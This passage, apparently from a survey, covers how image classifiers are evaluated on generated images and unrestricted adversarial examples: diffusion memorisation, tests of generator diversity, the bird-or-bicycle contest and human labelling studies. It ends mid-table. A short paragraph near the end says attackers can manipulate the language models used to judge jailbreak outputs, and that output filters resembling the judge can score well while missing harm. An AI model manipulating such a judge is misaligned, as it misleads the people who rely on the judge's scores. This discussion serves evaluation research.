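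*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses a diffusion model to add a disturbance gradually from a fixed random starting point, then measures how far a classifier's accuracy falls relative to its accuracy on other generated images, not on photographs. If the generator makes every object a little too easy to recognise, both accuracies rise and the comparison may still be fair. The comparison would mislead if the generator's realism changed with the strength of the disturbance, for instance if it rendered light snow well and heavy snow badly.

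## The case for keeping generated and real data apart

The argument for counting a generator's outputs as real data holds only if those outputs follow the data distribution. Developers see only a training set drawn from that distribution and a loss that eventually stops falling, so they can call a generator converged without knowing whether its outputs match the real data.

Suppose a developer trains a generator on 50,000 photographs of stop signs. "Converged" could then mean any of these:

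- Training has settled. Further steps no longer improve the loss or the pictures, but the generator may have settled on sunny signs seen from the front.
- The generator matches the data distribution. It produces every kind of stop sign photograph as often as cameras would, including kinds that are missing from the 50,000.
- The generator matches its training set. Each output is one of the 50,000 photographs, and all of them are equally likely.

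A generator that matches its training set produces real data, because its outputs are actual photographs. But the evaluator already has those photographs, and a classifier trained on them probably labels almost all of them correctly. A generator must match the data distribution to produce real data that are also new.

### Why a perfect fit reproduces the training images

To train a diffusion model, developers mix noise into the training images and have the network estimate the noise. This is equivalent to learning the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, start from a known formula for the noisy images when the training set is finite. At noise level t, each training image x_i turns into a cloud of noisy images around e^(−t)·x_i, with variance Δ = 1 − e^(−2t) in every pixel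 value. The score that minimises the loss is then

s(x) = Σ w_i · (e^(−t)·x_i − x) / Δ,

where the weights w_i add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖x − e^(−t)·x_i‖² / 2Δ). The score points from the noisy image x towards a weighted average of the training images, and the nearest ones have the most weight.

Suppose the squared distances from x to the centres of two of the clouds are 10 and 12. When Δ is 1, the nearer image has e¹, or about 2.7, times the weight of the other. When Δ is 0.1, it has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. As the noise disappears, all the weight shifts to one training image, and the reverse process ends at that image. Only a training set that grows exponentially with the number of pixel values would prevent this, and nobody has one that large.

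*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes how the exact optimum of flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, also reproduces only training samples. The ideal GAN result leads to the same conclusion if the training set replaces the data distribution. A diffusion model therefore produces new images only because its training does not reach the minimum of the loss.

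### When memorisation sets in

Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long training takes to get close enough to the minimum for copying to start. They trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 faces from CelebA, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

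Image quality, measured by FID, stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began at about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 307,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 4.9 million for 16,384. With fewer than about 330 faces, the network would start copying its training images before it produced good ones.

The delay also appeared when every step used the whole training set, so that all the networks had seen each of their images equally often. Seeing each image less often therefore doesn't fully explain it. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to neural networks learning smooth functions first, whereas the exact minimum is a very jagged function when there are many training images. Doubling the network's width roughly halved the time to both stages. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent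 the jagged function and never memorises.

These networks had at most 16 million parameters, and Bonnaire and colleagues trained them with plain gradient descent. In tests on artificial data, training with Adam, the method most developers use, reached both stages in far fewer steps. Larger networks can also memorise much sooner. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the widest network had memorised more than 95 percent of its data after 4,000 passes through the training set, while the narrowest had memorised barely 10 percent after 100,000.

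The share of outputs that are new can rise abruptly as the training set grows. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) measured this share for networks trained on a fixed budget. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 examples, the share rose from 33.8 to 100 percent for one network and from 17.4 to 83.6 percent for a larger one.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that most practical datasets are so large that memorising them would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. That is probably true of most outputs, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, both trained on huge datasets, reproduced some of their training images.

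A developer who stops training in time has a generator that has converged and does not copy its training data, but it may still not match the data distribution. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) describes how models trained on different samples of the same data produce nearly indistinguishable outputs once they stop memorising. This is encouraging, but two networks of the same design could agree because they smooth the data in the same wrong way.

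### Counting a generator's images by its duplicates

A generator can also fail by producing too few different images. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for this with the birthday paradox: in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. If a generator has N equally likely images, a batch of s images contains a duplicate with a probability of about

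1 − exp(−s² / 2N).

The probability of a duplicate in a batch of s images reaches one half when N is about 0.72·s². One can therefore estimate N from the batch size at which duplicates become common, without looking at all N images.

Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and then looked for near-duplicates by eye. For two GANs trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This implies about 115,000 different faces by the birthday-paradox formula, or 160,000 by Arora and Zhang's rougher rule of squaring the batch size. Both estimates are smaller than the training set, which had more than 200,000 photographs. A third GAN needed batches of 1,000, which implies about 720,000 faces by the formula and a million by the rule.

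The results on CIFAR-10 were worse. One of the best GANs of the time repeated an image in batches of 500 aeroplanes, but in batches of only 50 cars or frogs. Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of how many different images it could generate, which for frogs is about 2,500, compared with 6,000 in the dataset.

The repeated images looked quite different from their closest matches in the training set, so they were not copies. The output of these GANs therefore matched neither the data distribution nor the training set.

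The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. If one image made up 10 percent of the outputs, a batch of 20 would probably contain it more than once, even if the generator could produce millions of others. N would then be far too low, although the test would still have detected a real fault, since such a generator would not match the data.

These findings also limit how far the ideal GAN result applies, because that result assumes a discriminator of unlimited power. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a generator with few distinct images can almost completely fool a discriminator of limited size, and that the number of images needed grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size. When Arora and Zhang trained GANs with discriminators of different sizes, the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off.

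### Training on generated images, testing on photographs

The GANs in the birthday test are long out of date, but researchers still use a broader test, in which they train a classifier only on generated images and test it on photographs. If the generator matches the data distribution, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on photographs.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class and trained a classifier on the result. Accuracy on real photographs fell from 73.09 percent to 42.65 percent with images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, and to 54.83 percent with images from VQ-VAE-2, which isn't a GAN. But BigGAN-deep had the better FID (11.78 compared with 38.05, where lower is better), so a developer who relied on FID would have picked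 the generator that was further from the real data by this test.

A low score proves that the generated data don't match the real data, but a generator can score highly without producing a match. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that memorised its training set would score as well as the real data. The near-equal accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on generated images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for treating such images as real.

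Generated images still make worse training data than photographs, even though they look better than they used to. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes and trained classifiers on them. When the prompt was only the class name, newer models produced worse training data, even though they followed prompts better. Networks that locate objects showed the same decline. Their average precision (out of 100) was 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

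Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a loss of variety. They measured how densely generated images cluster around real ones and what share of real images has a generated image nearby. Many of the poorly performing generators produced images concentrated in a small part of the real range. Classifiers trained on photographs had comparatively little trouble with the generated images, so most individual images were realistic enough, though the collection as a whole was not.

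Detailed prompts helped a lot, especially with newer models, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote them by having a language model describe real photographs, which a developer without photographs could not do. The prompts also did little for fine texture. Part of the texture problem arises before any generation, in the component that compresses images into codes and expands them again. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real training photographs through this component of Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73.0 to 70.5 percent, but for classifiers that saw only the finest detail, it fell from 51.6 to 37.6 percent.

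Text-to-image models don't learn from ImageNet alone, so some of the gap may come from differences between ImageNet and their training images. A model could in principle match its own training distribution and still fail this test. The gap has the same consequences, whatever its cause, for an evaluator who wants to know how a classifier will do on a particular kind of photograph.

### Telling the two apart

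In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) reduced the difference in content between real and generated images by recreating individual photographs. They took 10,400 ImageNet pictures of big cats and bears, had a model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four current generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. A network trained to tell the 32,200 generated images from the photographs was right almost every time.

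If a classifier could perfectly separate generated images from photographs, their distributions would not overlap. Odunlami and colleagues prove that good results on generated images would then guarantee nothing about photographs, unless the classifier is limited in how abruptly it can change its answer. To show that a classifier can do well on generated images and fail on photographs, they trained a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with swapped labels. It misclassified 99.25 percent of the photographs but at most 0.5 percent of the generated images. If the two distributions had covered the same images, the labels would have conflicted and the network could not have learned both sets.

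Such a network would have to be trained deliberately. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images alone, and those with more errors on generated test images tended to have more on photographs. For Qwen-Image, error on generated images accounted for 92 percent of the variation in error on photographs. This is good evidence that generated images can help rank ordinary classifiers, although the two error rates can still differ. The result also fits the bound by Sehwag and colleagues, which limits how far robustness can differ between similar images.

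Generators also differ from one another. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* describes a classifier that identifies which of four generators made an image. The classifier kept its perfect score even after strong colour changes, so at most one of the four generators can match the distribution of real photographs.

Detectors are less accurate on images from generators they were not trained on. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free was 98.9 percent accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.3 but only 72.1 percent accurate on GPT-Image-2, and the best detector tested on GPT-Image-2 reached 76.4 percent. *SSAFE* (2026) reports better results on GPT-Image-1, an older model from the same family. Its detector correctly classified 94.2 percent of that model's images as generated and 98.3 percent of real photographs as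 real.

Generated images that circulate online are even harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) collected 600 generated or edited images about public events and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten visual detectors it tested did worse than their average on earlier benchmarks. For 37 percent of the fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors it evaluated classified the image as real.

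If a detector can separate generated images from photographs, the two distributions differ. A detector that fails does not show that the newest generators match the data, because it may be relying on the wrong features. Odunlami and colleagues obtained near-perfect results with a network trained on outputs of the same generators it had to recognise.

### Whether generated samples add information

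Particle physicists have debated what even a perfectly trained generator could add. They test theories by comparing measured collisions with simulated ones. Simulation is slow, so some proposed training a GAN on a modest number of simulated collisions and using it to generate the rest. Matchev and Shyamsundar (2020), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, objected that the generated data cannot be statistically better than the data the GAN learned from.

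The argument for keeping generated and real data apart is that a generated dataset depends only on the training recipe, the training data and some random numbers. Of these, only the training data contain information about the theory under test. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about their source.

They give the example of an analysis that needs 10,000 random draws from a distribution. A physicist makes 1,000 draws, fits a curve to them and takes the other 9,000 from the curve. An average estimated from 10,000 true draws would have a typical error of 1 percent of the distribution's standard deviation. With the mixed set, the error is about 3.3 percent, slightly worse than the 3.2 percent from the first 1,000 draws alone, because the other 9,000 inherit any error in those draws.

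Some physicists have suggested that GANs can "amplify" a dataset, and supporters have pointed to how well neural networks approximate functions. A fitted curve can be closer to the true distribution than the data it was fitted to. For example, suppose a physicist uses 1,000 draws from a normal distribution to estimate how often a value lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. The sample will contain one or two such values on average, so counting them gives a typical error of about 86 percent. Fitting a normal curve to the same sample and calculating the frequency from the curve reduces the error to about 24 percent. The improvement comes from knowing that the distribution is normal, and sampling from the fitted curve does not improve the estimate further.

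In a revision under the same title, Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2021) classed gains of this kind as better analysis, which they say is no substitute for more data. One referee found the distinction somewhat arbitrary. Another, Andy Buckley, thought the central theorem was a tautology and the main point already well known, but agreed that a smoothed version of the data need not be closer to the truth. He added that a GAN cannot fill in rare effects that its training sample missed. A third argued that the real fault was failing to carry the training data's uncertainty through to the final result. Matchev and colleagues agreed that doing so would make the analysis correct, but replied that it would also remove the reason for using a GAN, which was to reduce that uncertainty.

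Critics and supporters can both accept the calculation. They disagree about whether a generator's built-in assumptions should count as data, and those assumptions help only when they are true. An evaluator who trains a generator on 50,000 photographs and tests a classifier on a million of its outputs will get a very precise error rate, but the precision is mostly illusory. A generator trained on far more pictures than the evaluator has is more promising, because its outputs can carry information from pictures the evaluator never saw.

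### Choosing among a perfect generator's outputs

Suppose a generator had none of these problems and matched the data distribution exactly, labels included. An attacker draws 10,000 images from it and tries them on a copy of a classifier with a test error of 1 percent. The copy misclassifies about 100 of them, and the attacker submits only those. The classifier's accuracy on the submitted images is then zero, although its accuracy on the data distribution is still 99 percent.

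The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the distribution of submitted images is from the data distribution. It is the average, over the submitted images, of log(q/p), where q is an image's probability density among the submissions and p is its density in the data. All the submissions come from the 1 percent of the data distribution that the classifier gets wrong, so q is 100 times p for each one. The divergence is therefore log 100, or about 4.6 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

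This figure is the lowest divergence possible for an attacker who submits only mistakes. An attacker who searches the codes, as Song and colleagues did, will usually reach some mistakes more often than others, which increases the divergence. A more accurate classifier also increases it. With a test error of 0.1 percent, the divergence is about 6.9 nats, and the attacker needs 100,000 draws to find 100 mistakes.

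Zero accuracy on such images is therefore little evidence of how good the classifier is, since an attacker can get the same result against any classifier that is ever wrong. The number of draws is more informative because it shows how hard the mistakes were to find.

### Photographs chosen for being difficult

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a test set of unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. They downloaded labelled pictures from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and deleted any that the classifiers recognised in any of several crops or whose correct class received more than 15 percent confidence. They then limited how often each type of misclassification could appear and picked out clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the classifier filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and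 80 entered the test set.

The finished set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. The ResNet-50 classifiers used as filters score zero because the set includes only photographs they misclassified. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored about 2 percent, although classifiers usually reach at least 90 percent on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent.

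The shift also appeared in FID, which was about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A. Some of that difference may come from the different websites the images came from, rather than from selection. The ImageNet-A images are still real photographs, yet accuracy on them was a very poor estimate of accuracy on ImageNet.

The best later models recognise most of the pictures in ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists scores for models that match pictures with written class names, without training on the test's classes. A small model called SigLIP-B/16 scored 45.1 percent on ImageNet-A, CoCa scored 90.2 percent, and the largest Perception Encoder scored 92.6 percent, slightly above the human estimate. The pictures were hard for the networks of 2019 but are much easier for networks trained on billions of captioned images. The largest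 Perception Encoder still gets about 555 of the 7,500 pictures wrong, and it would score zero on a new test made up of only those pictures.

### What covariate shift explains

Song and colleagues use covariate shift to explain their attack, which is consistent with their assumption of an ideal generator. They define "ideal" only by which images the generator can produce and whether their labels are right, so an ideal generator can still produce some images more or less often than they appear in the real data.

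A generator could be ideal in this sense and still put snow on half its stop signs. Its random outputs would then come from a shifted distribution even before an attacker chose among them. The attacker's choice would account for the whole shift only if the generator's frequencies also matched those in real data.

The source of the shift matters for defence. Song and colleagues recommend either training methods that handle other input distributions or methods that reliably detect covariate shift. Detection could work against present generators, whose outputs differ from photographs in ways a network can learn. It would fail on any single image from a perfect generator, because the stop sign an attacker chose could equally well be an ordinary photograph that the classifier misclassifies.

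## Who decides the true label of an input that has no original

A perturbed test photograph keeps its original label, but a new photograph or a generated image has no label that the evaluator can trust. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) accept in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that human judges must therefore evaluate every image an attacker submits.

People can judge a few thousand images for a final test, but training a defence on generated images takes far more. Adversarial training inside a norm ball needs no human votes on labels, whereas Dunn and colleagues' 30 rounds of 80,000 generated images would have needed 12 million, at the five votes per image that Song and colleagues used. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a study in which 50 people each rate 100 images at about £215, or roughly 4 pence per rating. At that price, the votes would have cost about £500,000.

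### A contest about birds and bicycles

Brown and colleagues designed a contest in which attackers could submit any image and people would decide what it showed. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced it on Google's research blog. Attackers could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine existing pictures or use a generative model.

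In the contest, the classifier only had to tell birds from bicycles. People do this reliably on almost any picture, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on unmodified test images. But the task is still too hard for a program without machine learning. A task that such a program could solve would have defeated the purpose of the contest.

Under the proposed rules, a defence could label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It lost if it confidently gave the wrong label to even one valid image.

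1. A team submits a defence with readable code. The defence must correctly label at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures and may abstain on the rest. It must also withstand every attack image submitted so far.
2. A review board chooses promising defences and attaches a small prize to each, which is called staking. A team can also stake its own defence by putting up the prize money.
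3. Attackers receive the trained model, the code that runs it and the code that trained it. Each team may submit up to ten images a day.
4. At the end of each week, the organisers publish the images and send them to the judges. The first team to break a staked defence wins its prize, and teams that break it in the same week share the prize.
5. The first defence to survive for 90 days after staking wins half of the total prize pool. The other half pays for the attackers' prizes.

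At least three judges would look at each image. All of them had to answer "definitely yes" for one class, bird or bicycle, and "definitely no" for the other. Each also had to be confident that no other judge would disagree. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys and paintings did not count, but photorealistic renderings did.

Requiring judges to agree unanimously protects defenders from bad images. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts a certain kind of bad image 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote would accept 2.8 percent of these images, while a unanimous vote would accept only 0.1 percent. A team that submitted ten a day for 90 days would get about 25 accepted by majority vote, but only about one by unanimous vote. Defenders could appeal that one to the review board.

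The rule also rejects good images. If each judge is certain about a good image 95 percent of the time, a unanimous vote rejects 14 percent of them. This hinders attackers little, because they can upload a similar image and try again. Before awarding the main prize, the review board would also check every image the judges had rejected, in case one of them should have counted as breaking the defence.

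### Whether abstaining is too easy

A defence might win by abstaining on everything that doesn't resemble the private test pictures. Brown and colleagues kept those pictures secret and reserved the right to run further tests, so a team could not just memorise them, although it might learn something about them by making many submissions. A model that abstains because it detects tampering, or because an image is close to its decision boundary, meets the contest's aim of making no confident mistakes. Brown and colleagues explicitly allowed models to abstain on every adversarial input.

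This reply answers the charge of cheating, but a winning model could still be of little use because it might abstain on every unusual photograph, including ones no attacker made. A test set of ordinary pictures would not show this. How much that matters depends on what happens after the model abstains. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a home assistant that is unsure who should receive a message can ask its owner. A car that abstains on an unusual stop sign still has to decide whether to brake.

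### A perfect score and no contest

Before offering prizes, the organisers ran a warm-up to make sure that somebody could beat a fixed set of attacks. SPSA searched an ℓ∞ ball by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs. The boundary attack looked for small Euclidean changes by moving along the boundary between the two classes. A spatial attack tried many rotations and shifts. All of these attacks changed existing pictures, and the changed pictures kept their original labels, so the warm-up needed no judges to label new images.

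The project's front page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the leading scores as accuracies at 80 percent coverage, where coverage is the share of images on which a model does not abstain.

| Defence | Date | Clean images | Common corruptions | Spatial attack | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
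| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the defence with the perfect score. It used a training method from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) that makes the loss change almost linearly around each training image. Qin, Martens and colleagues proposed the method partly because networks trained on weak attacks that need little compute often fail against stronger ones.

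A perfect score on fixed attacks is little evidence of robustness by itself. Brown and colleagues had shown that adding random noise to each image and reporting only a 0 or a 1 for each class defeats both norm-ball attacks without making a classifier more robust. The noise keeps moving the boundary that one attack follows, and the rounded outputs give SPSA no gradient to estimate. Qin and Uesato's method was a serious defence, but the warm-up could not show how well it would classify a photograph taken to fool it.

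The full contest appears never to have opened. In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the perfect score and preparing to launch. The project's files last changed on 17 September 2020, which is still the date listed in Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a directory entry updated in December 2025. The rules for human judging therefore remained a proposal, and the organisers never settled the size of the prize pool.

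### The 2021 competition went back to given images

A later competition with a similar name did take place, but its contestants had to modify the ImageNet photographs they were given (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*). The target classifiers labelled the original photographs correctly. Contestants could make large, visible changes as long as each picture still showed the same thing.

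In the first two stages, a program scored each entry by multiplying the attack's success rate, an FID-based measure of naturalness, and an LPIPS-based measure of similarity to the original. The similarity term was meant to stop contestants from submitting other pictures found online. The organisers said such entries would often fool the classifiers but would be meaningless in this competition. Brown and colleagues' contest would have accepted the same pictures if they clearly showed a bird or bicycle.

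In the final stage, five people compared each successful attack image with its original. They voted on whether the meaning had changed and rated the attack image's quality. This is easier than assigning an unfamiliar image to one of 1,000 classes, because the judges can see what the picture is supposed to show.

About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The winners used ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, with budgets from 4 to 64 levels out of 255, and chose the smallest budget that fooled a separate set of classifiers. Their images scored 2.85 out of 5 for quality, and the runner-up's scored 2.3. Together with the final scores, these figures imply that the winners fooled the target on about 78 percent of images and the runner-up on about 92 percent, so the judging favored small changes even though visible ones were allowed.

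### Small changes that alter the true label

Inherited labels can also be wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small perturbations that change what people see but leave the classifier's answer the same. If x′ is a correctly classified original and x the altered image, then

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x′) and o(x) ≠ o(x′).

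If a perturbation changes an input's true label but not the model's prediction, the result is called an invariance-based adversarial example. The formal definition of a perturbation-based adversarial example excludes it, because that definition requires the true label to stay the same. A program that measures robust accuracy can't check whether the true label has changed, so it counts the model's prediction as correct, although people would call it a mistake.

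For each MNIST test digit, a program by Tramèr and colleagues searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit towards that digit as far as the budget permitted. When the budget limited the number of changed pixels, the program divided the difference between the two digits into clusters and applied only some of them. Changing 20 of its 784 pixels turned one 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

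Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 21 percent of digits and the researcher on 26 percent. With a budget of 0.4, the success rates rose to 37 and 88 percent. The labels for nearly all unmodified digits were unanimous.

They then tested a classifier certified to have at least 87 percent robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 digits that the program had altered with this budget, the classifier gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The certificate is still valid, but the label that the classifier keeps is wrong for many of these digits.

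Defences can make this problem worse. Among digits whose label the automated attack had changed with a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network matched the human label on 51 percent. The Binary-ABS defence matched it on 8 percent, although its measured robust accuracy at that budget was 60 percent. Training a network to ignore all changes of a given size also trains it to ignore the ones that change the true label.

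### Why a better distance cannot settle the label

One remedy would be to replace the norm with a distance whose ball around an input never contains inputs with a different true label. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer than any image of another class. They proved that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

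Suppose somebody had such a distance and one labelled picture of each class. They could classify a new image by finding the labelled picture closest to it. A new image of a bird would, by definition, be closer to the labelled bird than to the labelled bicycle. This method would work for any image people can label, so the distance would already solve the classification task.

Approximate distances can still be useful, and the evaluator can reduce the number of changed labels by choosing a small budget. The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset with classifiers trained to resist such large changes. They expected the same problem to appear on other datasets once defences improved.

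### How often people misread successful attacks

By 2024, the problem had appeared on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on a classifier with 73.71 percent robust accuracy, then the best result, and obtained 2,629 misclassified images. Three members of the research team labelled each image and said whether they were confident in their label. GPT-4 also labelled the images.

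Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this fairly generous standard, 727 images were invalid, which is 28 percent of the successful attacks and 7 percent of the whole test set. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

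Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent, because the benchmark had counted defensible answers as mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite error with their altered digits, on which a benchmark would count wrong answers as correct. Bartoldson and colleagues did not check the 7,371 images that the classifier got right and assumed that people would label them correctly too. Some of those images' true labels may also have changed, although AutoAttack doesn't search for such changes.

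Three judges from the same team are a small and unrepresentative panel. Some CIFAR-10 photographs are also hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels even without an attack, but this explains only part of the result, because the judges' average accuracy was 25 percent lower on the attacked images than on the same photographs before the attack.

These results make inherited labels look less reliable than judged ones. People accepted 72 percent of the successful perturbations in this study, while online workers had accepted 80 to 89 percent of the misclassified digits that Dunn and colleagues and Song and colleagues generated. Digits are easier to recognise than tiny photographs, and the studies used different voting rules, so the difference doesn't show that generated images are generally more valid. But both kinds of attack can produce images that no longer show the intended class, especially when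 the classifier is hard to fool, so an evaluator who checks labels only when an image has no original can miss invalid perturbed images.

### How researchers check images now

Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, surveyed attacks not limited by a pixel norm and found too few human evaluations. In their later paper on *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues cite three attack papers that ignored image quality, six that used only automated measures and seven that asked people. They found that none of the human studies was designed well enough to show whether changes go unnoticed. The studies often lacked checks for inattentive participants or a calculation of the sample size needed.

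*SCOOTER* sets a higher standard for human studies, but its participants judge whether an image looks modified, not what it shows. They had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs before rating images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). In the study of the most convincing attack, AdvPP, attacked images averaged −0.52 and real ones 0.59, a gap more than five times the permitted 0.2. AdvPP fooled the target classifier, an adversarially trained network, in only 8 percent of attempts, while NCF, a recolouring method that people noticed most easily, succeeded in 92 percent.

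A visible change doesn't necessarily alter the label, since a badly recoloured lizard is still a lizard. But Fazlija and colleagues describe the outputs of ACA, one of the diffusion attacks, as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract way. An evaluator who reuses the original label for such an image can't be sure it is correct.

Automated measures were poor substitutes for people even on the simpler question of visible changes. When Fazlija and colleagues ranked the attacks by combining eight such measures, NCF came first and AdvPP second to last, nearly the reverse of the human ranking. They also asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to rate every image. It rated 95.8 percent of the real images positively. It gave negative ratings to between 88.7 and 94.7 percent of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 61.4 percent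 of those from ACA and 29.5 percent of those from AdvPP. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90, so GPT-4o makes sense as a first filter for obvious failures.

An evaluator can also use a model to assign the label. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the original label for 44 percent of the images, while the three people averaged about 64 percent. An evaluator who relied on GPT-4 alone would have thrown out many valid images. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator whose labeling model shares the tested classifier's weaknesses would count the classifier's mistakes as correct answers.

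Other recent papers, such as those by Collins and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, use no human judges in their main tests of generated images. How much this affects the results depends on how often the generator fails to produce an image of the requested class. In the independent test of *NatADiff*, the attack by Collins and colleagues, classifiers assigned the requested class to 34.3 percent of images. If people rejected a fifth of the misclassified images, as they did with Dunn and colleagues' digits, accuracy on the remaining images would be about 39 percent. If they rejected half, it would be about 51 percent.

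Attacks on language models don't require a true label for the input, but the output is harder to judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was, so the attacker needs no original. Researchers usually use another language model to decide whether the answer is harmful.

Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can manipulate the judge as well as the model under test. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the harmful answers that the judge also misses. Human judges also have limits, because people without expert knowledge often cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

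## Whether robustness to perturbations carries over to generated inputs

A classifier that withstands every perturbation within the budget can still misclassify a generated image, as Song and colleagues showed with certified digit classifiers. If robustness to perturbations did carry over to generated images, evaluators could keep using the norm ball, which has exact rules and makes labels easy to obtain. By definition, a classifier that fails against perturbations also fails against an attacker who may submit anything.

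The definitions also cover only whether a classifier makes any mistakes, and in practice every image classifier makes some under both threat models. An evaluator wants to know whether the classifier with the higher robust accuracy will also make fewer mistakes on other kinds of input, and can learn this only from experiments.

### Training against one change and testing on another

The mildest test is to keep perturbing photographs but change the norm. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained the same large network twice on CIFAR-10, once against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and once against Euclidean perturbations of up to about 0.5. The ℓ∞ network was 70.69 percent accurate against ℓ∞ attacks. Huang and colleagues list its accuracy against Euclidean attacks as 69.78 percent, compared with 84.86 percent for the Euclidean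 network. Much of the robustness carried over, but the ℓ∞ network was about 15 points less accurate than the network trained against Euclidean perturbations.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a wider range of changes in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored them against six attacks, including adversarial fog, snow, smooth bending and changes to the JPEG encoding. Most of the networks had not been trained against these attacks. A score of 100 means a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained specifically against it. The table gives budgets in levels out of 255.

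| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
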